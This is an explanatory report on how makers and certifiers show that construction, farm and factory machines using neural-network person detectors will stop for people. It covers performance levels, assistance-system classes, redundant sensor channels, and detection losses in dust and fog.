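# Safety assurance of learned perception in construction, agricultural and factory machines

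## Machines, sensors and safety functions

Learned perception is software, usually a neural network trained on examples, that turns sensor data into statements such as "person, 6 metres ahead". Makers of construction, agricultural and factory machines use it to warn a driver, apply the brakes, or let a machine work without a driver. Safety assurance means showing, with evidence an outsider can check, that such a machine will stop when someone is in its way. It draws on machine safety engineering, which has decades of practice with switches, valves and light curtains, and on neural network research, where most safety work has been on road vehicles. The two disciplines fit together badly in places, mainly because machine safety engineers measure safety by how often parts fail, and a neural network can miss a person while every part is intact.

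### Three machines and their surroundings

On building sites, excavators and wheel loaders swing and reverse among people on foot, and their drivers cannot see all of them. The British contractor Balfour Beatty notes in its camera specification that accidents involving people on foot are relatively rare, but the weight and power of the machines often make them catastrophic. Across its UK operations, the company now requires excavators above 13 tonnes, wheeled loaders and several other types of plant to have cameras that recognise the human form. The trade outlet Power Progress reports that these cameras trigger an alarm for both the operator and the pedestrian.

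A driverless tractor has no operator to hear an alarm. CNH, which makes New Holland tractors, has developed one without a cab, the R4 Electric Power, for vineyards and orchards. At a panel hosted by the trade magazine iVT International in Cologne, Stefano Fiorati of CNH said the tractor can navigate by lidar and cameras where satellite positioning is unavailable, and that growers want it partly because they have to spray immediately after rain. He also said building sites are harder than fields because a field is a defined environment, whereas a construction machine keeps changing the ground it works on.

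Driverless trucks in factories carry pallets along aisles that people also use. This is probably the easiest of the settings, because the floor is flat, the light is steady, and the trucks have their own safety standard, ISO 3691-4. However, people can step out from behind a rack at very short range. In 2025 KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety in standards work, found that detection of people was still inadequate and danger zones were unclear. Its analysis of driverless farm machinery and a French institute's analysis of autonomous machines in industry and logistics both led to the demand for better technical protection. Until that exists, safety depends heavily on organisational measures, such as keeping people out of the area.

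A system's operational design domain (ODD) is the stated set of conditions its engineers designed it for, including the place, weather, light, speed and people present. The factory truck's ODD might be one lit hall, a top speed and trained staff. The loader's is much harder to write down because the site looks different every week. At the Cologne panel, Agni Biswas of Danfoss, a supplier of machine controls, called autonomy "a probability-based game" and said the biggest challenge is finding the conditions under which a system will fail. If that is right, engineers have to guess part of the first version of any ODD.

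### What the sensors measure and what the detector adds

A camera records how much light arrives from each direction. It captures outline and colour in fine detail, but a single camera does not measure distance, so software has to infer distance from an object's size and position in the image, or by comparing images from two cameras. A lidar measures distance by emitting pulses of laser light and timing their echoes. Light takes 40 billionths of a second to reach a person 6 metres away and return. By sending pulses in many directions, the lidar builds up a cloud of points, each with a measured distance.

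Radar uses the echoes of radio waves, which on vehicles are typically a few millimetres long. The change in frequency between signal and echo also shows how fast an object is approaching. Radar's picture is coarse, and a human body returns a far weaker echo than a steel container. An ultrasonic sensor times an echo of sound, which takes about 35 milliseconds to travel 6 metres and back. Its useful range is a few metres. A satellite receiver computes the machine's own position by comparing the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites. It can keep a tractor inside its field but cannot detect a person standing there, because it measures nothing about its surroundings.

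These measurements do not identify which objects are people, so a trained detector does this. It takes an image or a point cloud, marks each candidate object with a box, and gives the box a class label and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The software then discards every box whose score is below a threshold, and the rest of the control system acts on the remaining boxes. A score of 0.9 does not mean that nine in ten such boxes contain a person, unless somebody has checked that they do.

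Labels are useful on a building site because a simpler sensor, which needs none and stops the machine for any object, would stop for every heap of gravel. In *Principles for the testing of Person Detection Systems for Mobile Machinery* (2026), DGUV Test, the certification system of Germany's statutory accident insurers, defines a person detection system as a visual system that can tell persons from objects by their shape. In one of the tests, the system must not report an upright cylinder up to a metre high as a person.

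### Safety functions and their grades

A safety function is a function of a machine whose failure would increase the risk of injury. The loader's might be to bring the machine to a standstill when a person enters the zone behind it. Standstill is the safe state here, the condition a machine enters when it cannot rely on its safety function. The function depends on a sensor, logic and a brake, and it fails if any of them fails. DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide to the current edition of the basic standard for machine controls, lists what a designer must document for each safety function, including the event that triggers it, the required reaction and the permitted response time. The standard expressly covers mobile machines.

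A camera that only warns usually falls outside this scheme. DGUV Test's *Principles for the testing and certification of safety-related assistance systems on machinery* (2026) classes it as an assistance system, which needs no reliability grade because the user keeps full responsibility.

Where a safety function needs a grade, ISO 13849-1 defines five performance levels (PL), a to e. Designers determine the required level by asking whether the injury would be irreversible, whether people enter the danger zone often or stay there long, and whether they could still get out of the way. For a loader with people around it all day, the first two answers are yes, so the required level is PL d if a person can usually step aside and PL e if they hardly ever can.

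Each level corresponds to a range of dangerous failures per hour. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019) lists these ranges with the matching safety integrity level (SIL), the comparable grade in the IEC 61508 family of standards. The column in hours is calculated from the ranges.

| PL | Dangerous failures per hour | One failure in | Matching SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
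| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10,000 to 100,000 hours | none |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 100,000 to 333,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 333,000 to 1 million hours | 1 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 million to 10 million hours | 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 10 million to 100 million hours | 3 |

PL d means that the probability of a dangerous failure is between one in ten million and one in a million per hour. At the upper limit, a single machine running day and night would average one dangerous failure in about 114 years. A fleet of 1,000 such machines, each working 2,000 hours a year, would average two a year.

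### Three ways to fail

A relay can stick, or a valve can jam open. Such failures happen at random, and manufacturers can measure how often they occur across a large number of similar parts. Almost all the factors that determine a performance level concern these failures. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) lists the factors as the redundancy of the design, the mean time until a channel fails dangerously, the fraction of dangerous failures that diagnostics detect, and the resistance to a single cause that disables several channels together.

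A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the design, such as a wrong specification or a software bug. It happens again whenever the same circumstances recur, and only a change to the design, the manufacturing, the operating methods or the documentation removes it. It has no natural rate per hour, so ISO 13849-1 sets rules for specification, review and testing in addition to the hourly failure rate. Hauke and colleagues warn that even the best failure figures are no use if someone uses a product in the wrong environment.

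A machine can also miss a person when every part works as designed. For example, a worker kneels behind a formwork board, the camera delivers a sharp image and the computer runs without error, but the network gives the worker a detection score of only 0.2. Road vehicle engineers have a separate standard for this problem, ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), also about road vehicles, describes a perception module that fails to identify an object although no hardware has failed. The same thing can happen on a loader or a tractor, because it depends on the sensor and the network rather than the road. However, its frequency in road vehicles can't be assumed for these machines, because the scenes, postures and dirt are different.

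It seems more useful to distinguish this from a design mistake, although the definition of Hauke and colleagues could cover both, since retraining the network changes the design. A bug violates a specification, and an engineer can find the faulty line and correct it. But nobody can specify "person" in terms of pixels, and retraining the network to detect the kneeling worker may change its output for somebody else.

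For hardware, the figures rest on measured random failures. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) calls it technically infeasible to measure software safety in the same way, and argues that machine learning is harder still. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) does calculate a figure, though for a sign detector outside the machinery sector. It treats each image in which the detector misses the sign as a random failure with a constant probability, then calculates how reliably a rule over several images confirms a detection.

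The result of such a calculation depends heavily on whether it treats misses as independent. Suppose a network misses 5 per cent of images and processes ten a second. If the misses were independent, the probability of missing every image for a full second would be about one in ten trillion. But ten successive images of the same kneeling worker are nearly identical, and a network that misses the first will probably miss the rest. The 2025 paper describes this worst case, a consistently wrong response. The constant probability it uses applies to images drawn at random, but a machine on a site processes long runs of similar ones.

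As a rough example, suppose people enter the zone behind a loader ten times an hour and the detector misses one entry in a thousand. It would then miss one entry every 100 hours on average, which is 10,000 times the maximum failure rate for PL d. The comparison is not quite fair, because many misses cause no injury and the PL limit applies to failures of the control system. Still, to stay within that limit, the detector could miss no more than one entry in ten million. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, a study of driverless freight trains, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) concluded from the performance data available to them that a perception channel relying on neural networks alone cannot achieve SIL 3. They proposed pairing it with a conventional channel. Trains need to detect obstacles much further away than loaders do, so the data do not transfer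 directly, but SIL 3 covers the same range of failure rates as PL e.

Machinery standards have been slow to address learned perception. According to DGUV, the current ISO 13849-1 has no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2021), a technical report on machine learning, expressly excludes safety-related sensors. *Safety of machinery* (2026), a draft standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) on sensors that protect people, does contain limits on loss of detection caused by environmental interference, and separate minimum values for the probability of a correct decision.

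### What a missed second costs

A machine moving at 3 m/s, about the pace of a slow run, can need 3.75 m and 2 s to stop. In this example, the detector takes 0.3 s to report a person, the longest detection time that DGUV Test accepts, and the brakes take another 0.2 s to respond. The machine covers 1.5 m at full speed during that half second. It then brakes at 2 m/s² and travels another 2.25 m, which is the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration (9 ÷ 4).

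If the detector misses the person for one more second, the machine travels another 3 m and needs 6.75 m to stop. It now covers 4.5 m before the brakes take hold, so it hits someone standing 4 m away at full speed. Without the extra second, it would have stopped just short of her.

ISO 13855 links the placement of protective equipment to a person's approach speed as well as the machine's stopping performance. A person walking towards the machine at 1.6 m/s covers 3.2 m in the 2 s it takes to stop, so the detector has to pick her up at 6.95 m. If the detector misses her for one second, that distance grows to 11.55 m, which is beyond the 10 m limit of DGUV Test's test area. Ground conditions matter as well, even with a perfect detector. On wet grass that halves its deceleration, a tractor needs 6 m to stop instead of 3.75 m.

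### Missed detections against false stops

A missed detection occurs when a person or obstacle is in the monitored area and the system does not report it in time. A false stop occurs when the machine stops or slows although nothing dangerous is there. Lowering the threshold on the confidence score reduces missed detections but increases false stops. For example, a network might assign a score of 0.35 to a worker half hidden in dust and 0.40 to a shovel stuck upright in a heap of sand. At a threshold of 0.5, the software discards both, and the machine keeps driving towards the worker. At 0.3, the software treats both as people, and the machine stops for the shovel each time it passes. Because the shovel scores higher than the worker, any threshold low enough to detect the worker also makes the machine stop for the shovel. Telling them apart requires a better network or more information, for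 instance from a second sensor.

Researchers often summarise how well a score separates right from wrong answers in one figure, the AUROC, which is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), a paper on lidar detectors for road vehicles, points out that this figure does not show whether a particular threshold meets a particular limit. This limitation comes from the statistic itself, so it applies equally to a factory truck. A site manager needs to know how many people the detector will miss, and how often the machine will stop unnecessarily, at the threshold the maker has set.

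False stops can make a machine less safe over weeks, even though standstill is the safe state, because an annoyed driver may tape over the camera and leave the system unable to detect anyone. DGUV Test names incorrect warnings as a cause of lost trust and acceptance, and the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires designers to minimise any motivation to defeat a safety function.

### Disturbance, jamming, spoofing and adversarial input

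Influences from outside the machine can cause either error. A disturbance is an unintended influence, such as dust, glare, vibration, or the laser pulses of a second truck in the same aisle. Jamming drowns out the signal a sensor needs, so the sensor measures nothing useful. Satellite receivers are especially vulnerable because the signals are extremely faint when they reach the ground. Spoofing sends a sensor a false signal that it registers as real, such as laser pulses timed like the echo of a wall that does not exist, or imitation satellite signals that shift a tractor's computed position across a field boundary. An adversarial input is an object or pattern designed to make the trained model give a wrong answer even when the sensor, such as a camera, records it accurately.

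Jamming can often be detected because readings vanish, and the machine can then go to its safe state. After successful spoofing, or with an adversarial object in view, the data can look normal, and a self-test that checks for dead components will pass. These influences can all cause a missed detection without breaking a part, so the hourly failure figure behind a performance level doesn't measure how often they will.

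## Where the learned detector sits in the safety system

The same person detector, with the same miss rate, can need hardly any proof of reliability on one machine and a great deal on another, because the consequences of a miss depend on what the machine does with the detector's output. Suppose a wheel loader is reversing and the detector on its rear camera misses a kneeling worker. If the camera only warns, the alarm stays silent and the driver has to notice the worker himself. If the loader also has a safety scanner, the scanner should stop it anyway. If the loader has no driver and no other sensor, it keeps reversing.

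### Five classes of assistance system

DGUV Test divides assistance systems on machines and commercial vehicles into five classes. Its principles, in force since February 2026, require a performance level or SIL for only one class.

| Class | What the system does | Example | PL or SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Informs the driver | Camera picture, night vision | Not required |
| B | Warns the driver | Alarm when a camera detects a person | Not required |
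| C | Intervenes, but does not count as risk reduction | Braking to standstill for a person | Not required, but the design must take functional safety into account |
| D | Intervenes and counts as risk reduction | The same braking function, or assistance with automated driving and loading | Required, for example under ISO 13849-1 |
| E | Runs the machine fully automatically, with no override | Driverless driving and loading | Outside the document |

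The same camera, network and brake can fall into class C or class D. DGUV Test gives a person detector that brakes the machine to a standstill as an example of class C, but the detector moves to class D if it is part of the risk reduction strategy, the measures the maker relies on to make the machine acceptably safe. A maker who chooses class C is therefore claiming that the loader would be acceptably safe with the detector switched off. If that is true, a missed detection leaves people no worse off than beside an older loader without a camera.

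The claim gets weaker once drivers are used to the brake. After six months of the loader stopping for people, a driver may look over his shoulder less often, and then a miss does leave people worse off. DGUV Test addresses part of this problem by requiring systems in classes A to C to automatically detect and signal failures that the user would not notice. A driver who deactivates a braking function must also see a permanent signal that it is off. Such diagnostics can detect a failed camera, but they can't detect that the system missed a kneeling worker because it gave him too low a score.

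Netzwerk Baumaschinen's *Personen-/Objektdetektion, Warnung in Gefahrenbereichen* (2026), a guide from a German network of manufacturers, authorities and accident insurers, is stricter. It advises that any active intervention in a machine's behaviour must meet the criteria of functional safety, the discipline that deals with control systems people's safety depends on. For class C, DGUV Test wants makers to consider those criteria but doesn't ask for a grade. Anyone buying a loader with a camera that triggers the brakes should probably ask which class the maker has claimed, because the class determines whether anyone had to calculate a failure rate.

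One of the guide's examples is a wheel loader that brakes automatically when reversing if it detects any obstacle within about 2.5 m or a person within about 6 m. With the 0.5 s delay and 2 m/s² deceleration from the earlier stopping example, the loader can stop within 6 m from 4 m/s, but within 2.5 m only from 2.3 m/s (about 8 km/h) or less. So if the detector mistakes a person for an object, the loader still brakes, but above 8 km/h it brakes too late. The driver remains responsible throughout, which suggests class C.

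### A detector that only warns

In LUIS Technology's *LUIS EDGE AI® CAMERA*, the network runs inside the camera. When it detects a person in a warning zone, the camera sends a signal to the cab, and the driver has to hear or see it, understand it and brake. At 3 m/s, a driver who takes one second to react adds 3 m to the stopping distance, so the warning zone has to be 3 m longer.

The Hamburg company claims the camera alerts the driver only when necessary, without false alarms from harmless objects. It also says the camera is certified under DGUV Test's principles for assistance systems and the companion principles for person detectors. It gives no figures for missed people or unnecessary alarms.

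For a pure warning, this may be acceptable. The driver still has mirrors, a monitor and the duty to look, so an alarm that fails to sound adds no danger as long as the driver would have looked anyway. But that can stop being true on site, after the maker has finished its tests. Netzwerk Baumaschinen advises that an employer may do without a banksman, the person on foot who guides a reversing driver, only if equipment such as cameras or assistance systems ensures complete monitoring of the path. An employer who removes the banksman because the loader has a warning camera is relying on a class B device for the risk reduction the banksman provided, although nobody has graded it for that use.

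Changing the settings can have a similar effect. SICK's *VISIONARY A-ASSIST* is a stereo camera with trained software for construction, farm and other machines. Users can program its alert distances and automatic stop commands. It would fall into class B if it only gave alerts, but it belongs in class C once a stop command acts on the brakes, or in D if the machine's safety calculation relies on that stop.

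### A separate channel that can always stop the machine

Makers of driverless factory trucks usually rely on a conventional safety scanner to protect people. The scanner sweeps a laser beam across a plane, often close to the floor, and measures the distance to whatever reflects it. Engineers define a protective field in front of the truck. If anything reflects the beam inside that field, a safety controller cuts the drive and applies the brakes, so the scanner does not have to distinguish a person from a pallet.

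A learned detector can then guide the rest of the driving. It can recognise people early, so that the truck slows down before they reach the protective field, and it can help the truck steer around a pallet that a simpler truck would wait behind. If the detector misses someone, the truck comes closer than it should and the scanner forces a hard stop, which the network cannot cancel. The detector's errors therefore cause delays and discomfort, while the evidence that people are protected concerns the scanner, the safety controller and the brakes.

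This works only if the protective field is at least as long as the stopping distance. With the same delay and deceleration as before, a truck needs 1.3 m to stop from 1.5 m/s and 3.75 m from 3 m/s, so the field has to grow with speed. The speed measurement that selects the field therefore becomes part of the safety function. The field also needs an allowance for people walking towards the truck.

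The Swiss company Embotech has applied a version of this design to driverless yard tractors, which haul trailers and containers around ports and factory yards. Its chief technology officer, Alexander Domahidi, describes one path that uses AI to drive in mixed traffic and "a deterministic safety path that safeguards the AI". Embotech says all the safety-critical functions are on the tractor. It has announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, issued an EC type-examination certificate for the system, and it says its customers include the APM Terminals site at Maasvlakte II.

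The company says the certificate covers functional safety, electrical safety, electromagnetic compatibility and cybersecurity. Its announcement mentions alignment with ISO 13849 but doesn't give a performance level or identify the sensors on the safety path. The word "deterministic" doesn't rule out learned perception on that path, because a trained network with fixed parameters can also give the same output for the same input. Embotech's contrast between the two paths makes conventional detection more likely, but a port operator should check this in the certificate.

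A growing number of safety-rated sensors could serve as the separate channel. Drives & Controls' *First 3D ToF camera opens up a new dimension in safety* describes a SICK camera, certified to PL c, that measures distance from the travel time of light. It monitors a volume instead of a plane, so it can also protect against collisions with overhanging loads. All About Industries' *Sonair unveils world's first safety-certified 3D ultrasonic sensor for robots* reports a PL d and SIL 2 rating for a sensor that uses sound, with fewer than one dangerous failure per about 6.7 million hours (1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour). The sensor's type-examination certificate was issued by exida, a notified body, which is an independent organisation designated to assess such products.

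### Crops, dust and spoil heaps

On a factory floor, a machine should stop for almost anything inside the protective field. In a maize field, however, the crop fills the scanner's plane, so a tractor with a plain scanner could never drive into it. A wheel loader has to drive into a heap of gravel to do its job. A dust cloud can reflect enough laser light to look like an obstacle, and on sloping ground the beam may hit the soil a few metres ahead.

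Better weather resistance solves only part of this. TÜV Rheinland's *First-ever Certification of a Safety Laser Scanner for Outdoor Use* concerns a SICK scanner that stops a machine for a person and has to keep working in fog, rain or snow. TÜV Rheinland suggests using it on airport passenger airbridges and driverless transport vehicles, which usually run on paved ground. Software can filter out raindrops because each one is tiny and gone by the next sweep, but this filtering wouldn't remove a spoil heap, which is solid and stays in place like a person lying on the ground.

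Engineers can mount the scanner above the crop, but it may then miss a kneeling person. If they shorten the protective field instead, the machine has to move very slowly. They could also let the network override the scanner, so that the tractor continues when the network recognises only maize in the camera image. This would reduce false stops but remove most of the scanner's protection.

Suppose the camera's neural network misses one person in 100, the scanner misses one in 1,000, and the misses are independent. If either channel can stop the machine, the machine fails to stop only when both miss, once in 100,000 encounters. If the network can cancel the scanner's stop, the machine stops only when both channels detect the person. It then fails to stop about once in 91 encounters, which is worse than either channel alone. A network that can cancel a stop is part of the safety function, even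 if the maker doesn't classify it that way, and would need the evidence required for that role.

The problem also occurs on fixed plant. In concrete works, a scraper drags sand and gravel up from storage bays. Netzwerk Baumaschinen explains that an operator in a cabin used to watch the danger zone and could stop the scraper if someone walked in to take a sample. The scraper now runs almost without an operator, but drivers still deliver material with lorries and loaders. Because the plant has to keep running despite the heaps in front of the bays, developers are building a protective device in which a trained classifier would itself make the safety decision from camera images. They plan to submit the device to a notified body.

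Yard tractors probably got a separate safety path early because their surroundings resemble a factory floor. They work outdoors and in traffic, but on hard, mostly level ground with no crop to drive through. A certificate for such a tractor is therefore weak evidence that the same design would work on a combine harvester or an excavator.

### A detector that is itself the safety function

John Deere's driverless field tractors rely on a neural network to stop the machine. When Deere presented its autonomous 8R tractor in January 2022, it described six pairs of stereo cameras and a network that classifies each pixel in about a tenth of a second. The tractor continues or stops depending on the result. The retrofit kit for large tractors that Deere presented in 2025 has 16 cameras. If no conventional sensor backs up the cameras, the network is the safety function, and the only other protection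 is that few people have a reason to walk across a field during tillage.

Invanta's *Safer industry thanks to AI* (2025) makes the clearest claim that a learned person detector has a SIL certificate. Invanta makes a camera sensor that stops an industrial machine when it detects a person in a critical zone. The company says the sensor has a functional safety certificate for SIL 1 under EN 61508 and calls it the first of its kind in the world. The loader with people around it all day needs PL d or e, so SIL 1 would be too low for it.

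A buyer would also need to know whether the certificate covers only the camera's electronics and the software that runs the network, or also the training data and a measured miss rate. They would need to know the lighting, distances and clothing for which it is valid, too. A SIL 1 rating alone doesn't specify any of this. Invanta's description of a certified sensor is therefore good evidence that an assessor has accepted a product of this type, but it gives little indication of how many people the sensor will miss in a particular hall.

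Some companies describe their products in similar terms without a certificate. LUIS Technology offers what it calls the first safe AI camera, in which a safety controller monitors the video pipeline and the network. The company calls the architecture "certifiable" under ISO 26262, a road-vehicle standard, and calls itself "safety ready", but it states no PL or SIL for the camera.

Work at the Munich research institute Fraunhofer IKS shows how far a detector can be from even a modest grade. In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) used three ceiling cameras to watch a robot arm in a production area. The arm has to stop for a person but keep working when only a driverless truck goes past, which a light barrier could not manage. In *PROTECT*, the institute's project behind the paper, the arm slows when a person enters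 a middle zone and stops when one enters the inner zone. The institute calls the safety of AI components an open issue.

The researchers set their target at the upper limit of PL b, which is fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. They tested the detector on 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, and it missed 1,897 of them, about 25 per cent. They had deliberately included difficult cases, such as people hidden behind objects or completely covered by clothing, so this figure does not represent the miss rate on an ordinary shift. It does show that the detector performs poorly on the cases that matter most for safety.

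Kurzidem and colleagues calculated that combining nine consecutive images would meet the target, because 0.2518 to the ninth power is about four in a million. But that is the probability for each group of nine images, and the PL b limit is a rate per hour. At ten images a second, an hour contains 4,000 such groups. If the misses were independent and a person were always present, the detector would miss the person in all nine images of a group about once every 60 hours. If people were present for only six minutes in each hour, this would happen about once every 600 hours. With someone always present, meeting the limit would take groups of 15 images, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.4 m in that time. The arm would also have to stop whenever the detector reported a person in any image of the group, so every brief false detection would cause a false stop.

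The more serious problem is that the calculation requires misses to be independent from one image to the next. The researchers state this condition, but their results show that misses have systematic causes. The detector performed poorly on a person bending down to tie a shoe and on one whose body was mostly hidden by a box. The researchers also name protective suits as a likely cause of misses. Someone who takes five seconds to tie a shoe appears in 50 nearly identical images, so combining them adds little information.

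The proposed remedies are different camera angles and a conventional motion detector that needs no training. The motion detector can pick up a crouching person whom the network does not recognise, if the person moves. But both methods use the same cameras, and both could miss a worker who has collapsed beside the robot, because that person may be in an unusual pose and completely still.

### When one cause blinds both channels

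Adding a second channel helps most when it fails for different reasons from the first. The example above assumed that the camera and scanner miss people independently, so miss rates of one in 100 encounters for the camera and one in 1,000 for the scanner gave a joint rate of one in 100,000. Suppose instead that dust hides the person from both in one encounter in 5,000. The machine fails to stop in all of these encounters, and in a few others where both channels miss for separate reasons.

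Dust causes both sensors to miss in 0.0002 of all encounters. For other reasons, the camera misses in about 0.0098 of encounters and the scanner in 0.0008. Multiplying these two rates gives about 0.000008 for joint misses not caused by dust. The total is 0.000208, or one joint miss in roughly 4,800 encounters, about 21 times as many as if all misses were independent. For the loader with ten people an hour entering its danger zone, this means a joint miss every 480 hours instead of every 10,000.

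Improving the network would hardly help. If its maker reduced the camera's miss rate from one in 100 to one in 1,000 but the dust stayed the same, the joint rate would fall only from one in 4,800 to one in 5,000. The maker would do better to spend the money on a sensor that works in dust, or on a monitor that detects the dust and stops the machine.

Testing the two channels separately would not reveal this. In the example, dust causes only one in 50 of the camera's misses and one in five of the scanner's. Each channel could meet its own requirement while the pair falls far short of the requirement for the two together. Engineers have to test both in the same encounters, in the conditions most likely to affect both, and count how often both channels miss the same person.

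Whether dust makes a scanner miss a person depends on the scanner's settings. An unfiltered scanner may treat thick dust as an obstacle and stop the machine, which is inconvenient but safe. If engineers tune the scanner to ignore dust so that the machine can keep working, the filter may also discard the weak reflection from a person inside the cloud. Filtering to reduce false stops can therefore make dust a common cause of failure in both channels.

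Two sensors in one product can fail from the same cause. The device described in IEN Europe's *AI Camera for Collision Warning in Industrial Environments* combines a camera and person detection network with a second camera that measures distance by the travel time of light. These methods complement each other well because the distance measurement doesn't depend on the colour of someone's jacket, and the picture helps to distinguish people from objects. However, both use light, and a splash of mud could cover both lenses. Radar or ultrasound would share fewer causes of failure with the camera, although a loose bracket or an interrupted power supply could still disable both sensors.

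Using two trained networks raises the same question. Bermuth, Poeppel and Reif built a system at the University of Augsburg that uses redundant methods to find people and their joints, and they report that it reliably stopped a robot before a collision in a real-world trial. This is evidence that the approach can work. But if almost everybody in the training pictures stands upright, both networks may miss the kneeling worker, even if one looks for whole bodies and the other for elbows and knees. Developers who claim that the networks are independent need to count how often both miss the same person, because different program code is not enough to establish independence.

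### What collision investigations have found

Accident statistics rarely show whether a detector could have prevented an injury. In its edition for industrial trucks, Netzwerk Baumaschinen cites German insurance figures of 18,491 reportable accidents in 2023, seven of them fatal and 294 leading to permanent incapacity for work. In 46.6 per cent of cases, a truck crushed, struck or ran over the victim. These figures include trucks that people push or steer by hand and do not separate driverless trucks from the rest.

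Published investigations of driverless machines are scarce. In one of the better-known cases, Western Australia's mines regulator examined a 2014 collision between a driverless haul truck and a crewed water cart. The cart turned into the truck's path at an intersection. The truck's system detected the cart and reacted, but too late to avoid the collision. The regulator criticized how the mine managed changes to the roads in its control system, and the cart driver's limited awareness of where the truck was going.

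Perception was therefore not the main cause. A better detector would have detected the cart at about the same time, because the cart was not in the truck's path until the turn. Slower speeds at intersections or a clearer display of the truck's route would have been more likely to prevent the collision. The case is also weak evidence about neural networks, since haul trucks of that period relied mainly on satellite positioning, radio links, and conventional radar or lidar.

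No comparable investigation of a driverless farm machine appears to be public. Few of these machines work without anyone nearby to supervise them, so the absence of reports is weak evidence about their safety. To find out whether a network had missed someone, an investigator would need the images, the confidence scores and the time of the brake command. Unless the maker has designed the machine to keep these records, the investigator may be unable to tell a missed detection from a late one.

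## Dust, rain, light and dirt

The detector misses more people in dust or low sun. A loader reversing over dry ground raises its own dust, and a tractor that works until evening may have to drive into the sun. Suppose the detector misses one person in 1,000 in clear air and one in ten in dust, and dust is in the air for 5 per cent of the working time. It then misses about six people in 1,000 overall, and 84 per cent of those misses happen in the dust. A maker who tested only on clear days would report about a sixth of the true miss rate.

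### Lidar in dust and fog

Dust grains and water droplets scatter light out of a lidar pulse on its way to the target and again on its way back. The echo from a target at distance R is proportional to exp(−2αR)/R². The R² accounts for the spreading of the reflected light, which also happens in clear air, and the exponential accounts for the loss to dust and droplets. The extinction coefficient α is the rate per metre at which the air removes light from the beam, and the 2 accounts for the return trip. If α is 0.05 per metre, a target at 20 m returns exp(−2), or about 13.5 per cent, of its clear-air signal.

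The table gives the formula's results for a lidar that can only just detect a dark jacket at 50 m in clear air. Visibility here means 3/α, the distance over which about 95 per cent of the light is lost.

| Extinction per metre | Visibility | Signal left at 10 m | Signal left at 20 m | Range for the dark jacket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 300 m | 82% | 67% | 35 m |
| 0.05 | 60 m | 37% | 13.5% | 19 m |
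| 0.2 | 15 m | 1.8% | 0.03% | 9 m |

In the earlier stopping example, the machine had to detect a walking person at 6.95 m. Even the thickest dust in the table would leave enough signal for that. At such short distances, the light that the dust itself reflects is probably the bigger problem.

Phillips, Guenther and McAree (2017), in *When the Dust Settles*, measured this on a commercial lidar. When the sensor registered dust, it measured the distance to the front edge of the cloud, so the cloud looked like a surface instead of random noise. Dust began to affect the readings when less than about 71 to 74 per cent of the light passed through the air, but the lidar could still measure the distance to a dull target when only 6 per cent did. So over a wide range of dust densities, the sensor receives echoes from both a person and the dust. If it registers the dust instead of the person, the machine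 may stop unnecessarily. *Hybrid Aerial-Ground Vehicle Autonomy in GPS-denied Environments* (2024) describes a vehicle in a tunnel that kept trying to avoid a dust cloud, which stayed a constant distance ahead of it.

Engineers can choose which echo a lidar reports. Otsuki, Emmey and colleagues (2026), in *Autoware in Construction*, compared the settings while adapting road-vehicle software to a large dump truck. With the "strongest" echo, nearby dust dominated the point cloud, but with the "last" (farthest) echo, the ground and objects behind the dust reappeared. The team then filtered out weak echoes above ground level, because dust reflects little light and the cones and mannequin behind it still gave strong echoes.

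The evidence for this consists of example scenes without detection rates, and both steps could cause missed detections. A beam that clips a person's arm and then hits a wall returns its last echo from the wall, so keeping only the last echo erases the person's outline. The ground behind the dust also gave weak echoes, so the filter can misclassify a solid surface as dust, and it might do the same with a person in dark, muddy clothes.

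Meltebrink, Komesker and colleagues (2022), in *REDA*, measured how fog affects sensors on a farm. Their outdoor test stand in Germany moves a child-sized dummy around 15 sensors, day and night, and records every six milliseconds whether each sensor reports a detection. Their published example uses 141 measurements from a flat-scanning lidar with no weather filter. In fog with visibility below 200 m, the lidar's detection area grew well beyond the area they had set, because it responded to the fog as well as the dummy. At a visibility of exactly 200 m, the extinction coefficient α is only 0.015 per metre, and a target at 10 m keeps 74 per cent of its signal. False stops can therefore begin long before the lidar fails to detect a person.

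In denser clouds, lidar loses the target completely. *Modelling of LIDAR sensor disturbances by solid airborne particles* (Hadj-Bachir, de Souza and colleagues, 2021) describes a garage experiment in which flour, cement and chalk dust were released 6 m from two automotive lidars. The lidars could detect a car at 16 m and a truck at 40 m through a thin cloud, but neither through a dense one. *ShotcreteDepth* (2026) reports a similar loss on a building site where workers were spraying concrete. One solid-state lidar returned no distances in the particle-filled air, and the team recorded its data with a rotating lidar and a stereo camera instead.

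By contrast, *AVD* (2026), a study of a remotely operated wheelchair, found only small losses. In 2,025 scans, the wheelchair's lidar kept 92.6 per cent of its clear-air returns in dust and 95.9 per cent in mist. The returns came from nearby objects in general, so these percentages don't show that the lidar detected a particular target.

The results range from almost no loss to total loss, and much of the difference probably comes from how thick the dust was. The studies have no common measure of dust density, so nobody can tell which result applies to a particular quarry. *Intelligent Sensing and Adaptive Control for Low-Loss Soybean Harvesting*, a 2026 review, found the same gap in studies of harvesters and warned against using assumed percentage losses in place of the missing data. A claim that a sensor works in dust is of little use to a buyer unless it includes the visibility.

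### Cameras in glare, darkness and mud

Dust affects a camera somewhat less than a lidar because the light from a worker passes through it only once. The worker's contrast with the background falls roughly with exp(−αR), so at 20 m and an α of 0.05 per metre, 37 per cent remains. A worker in a sand-coloured jacket in front of a heap of sand has little contrast even in clear air.

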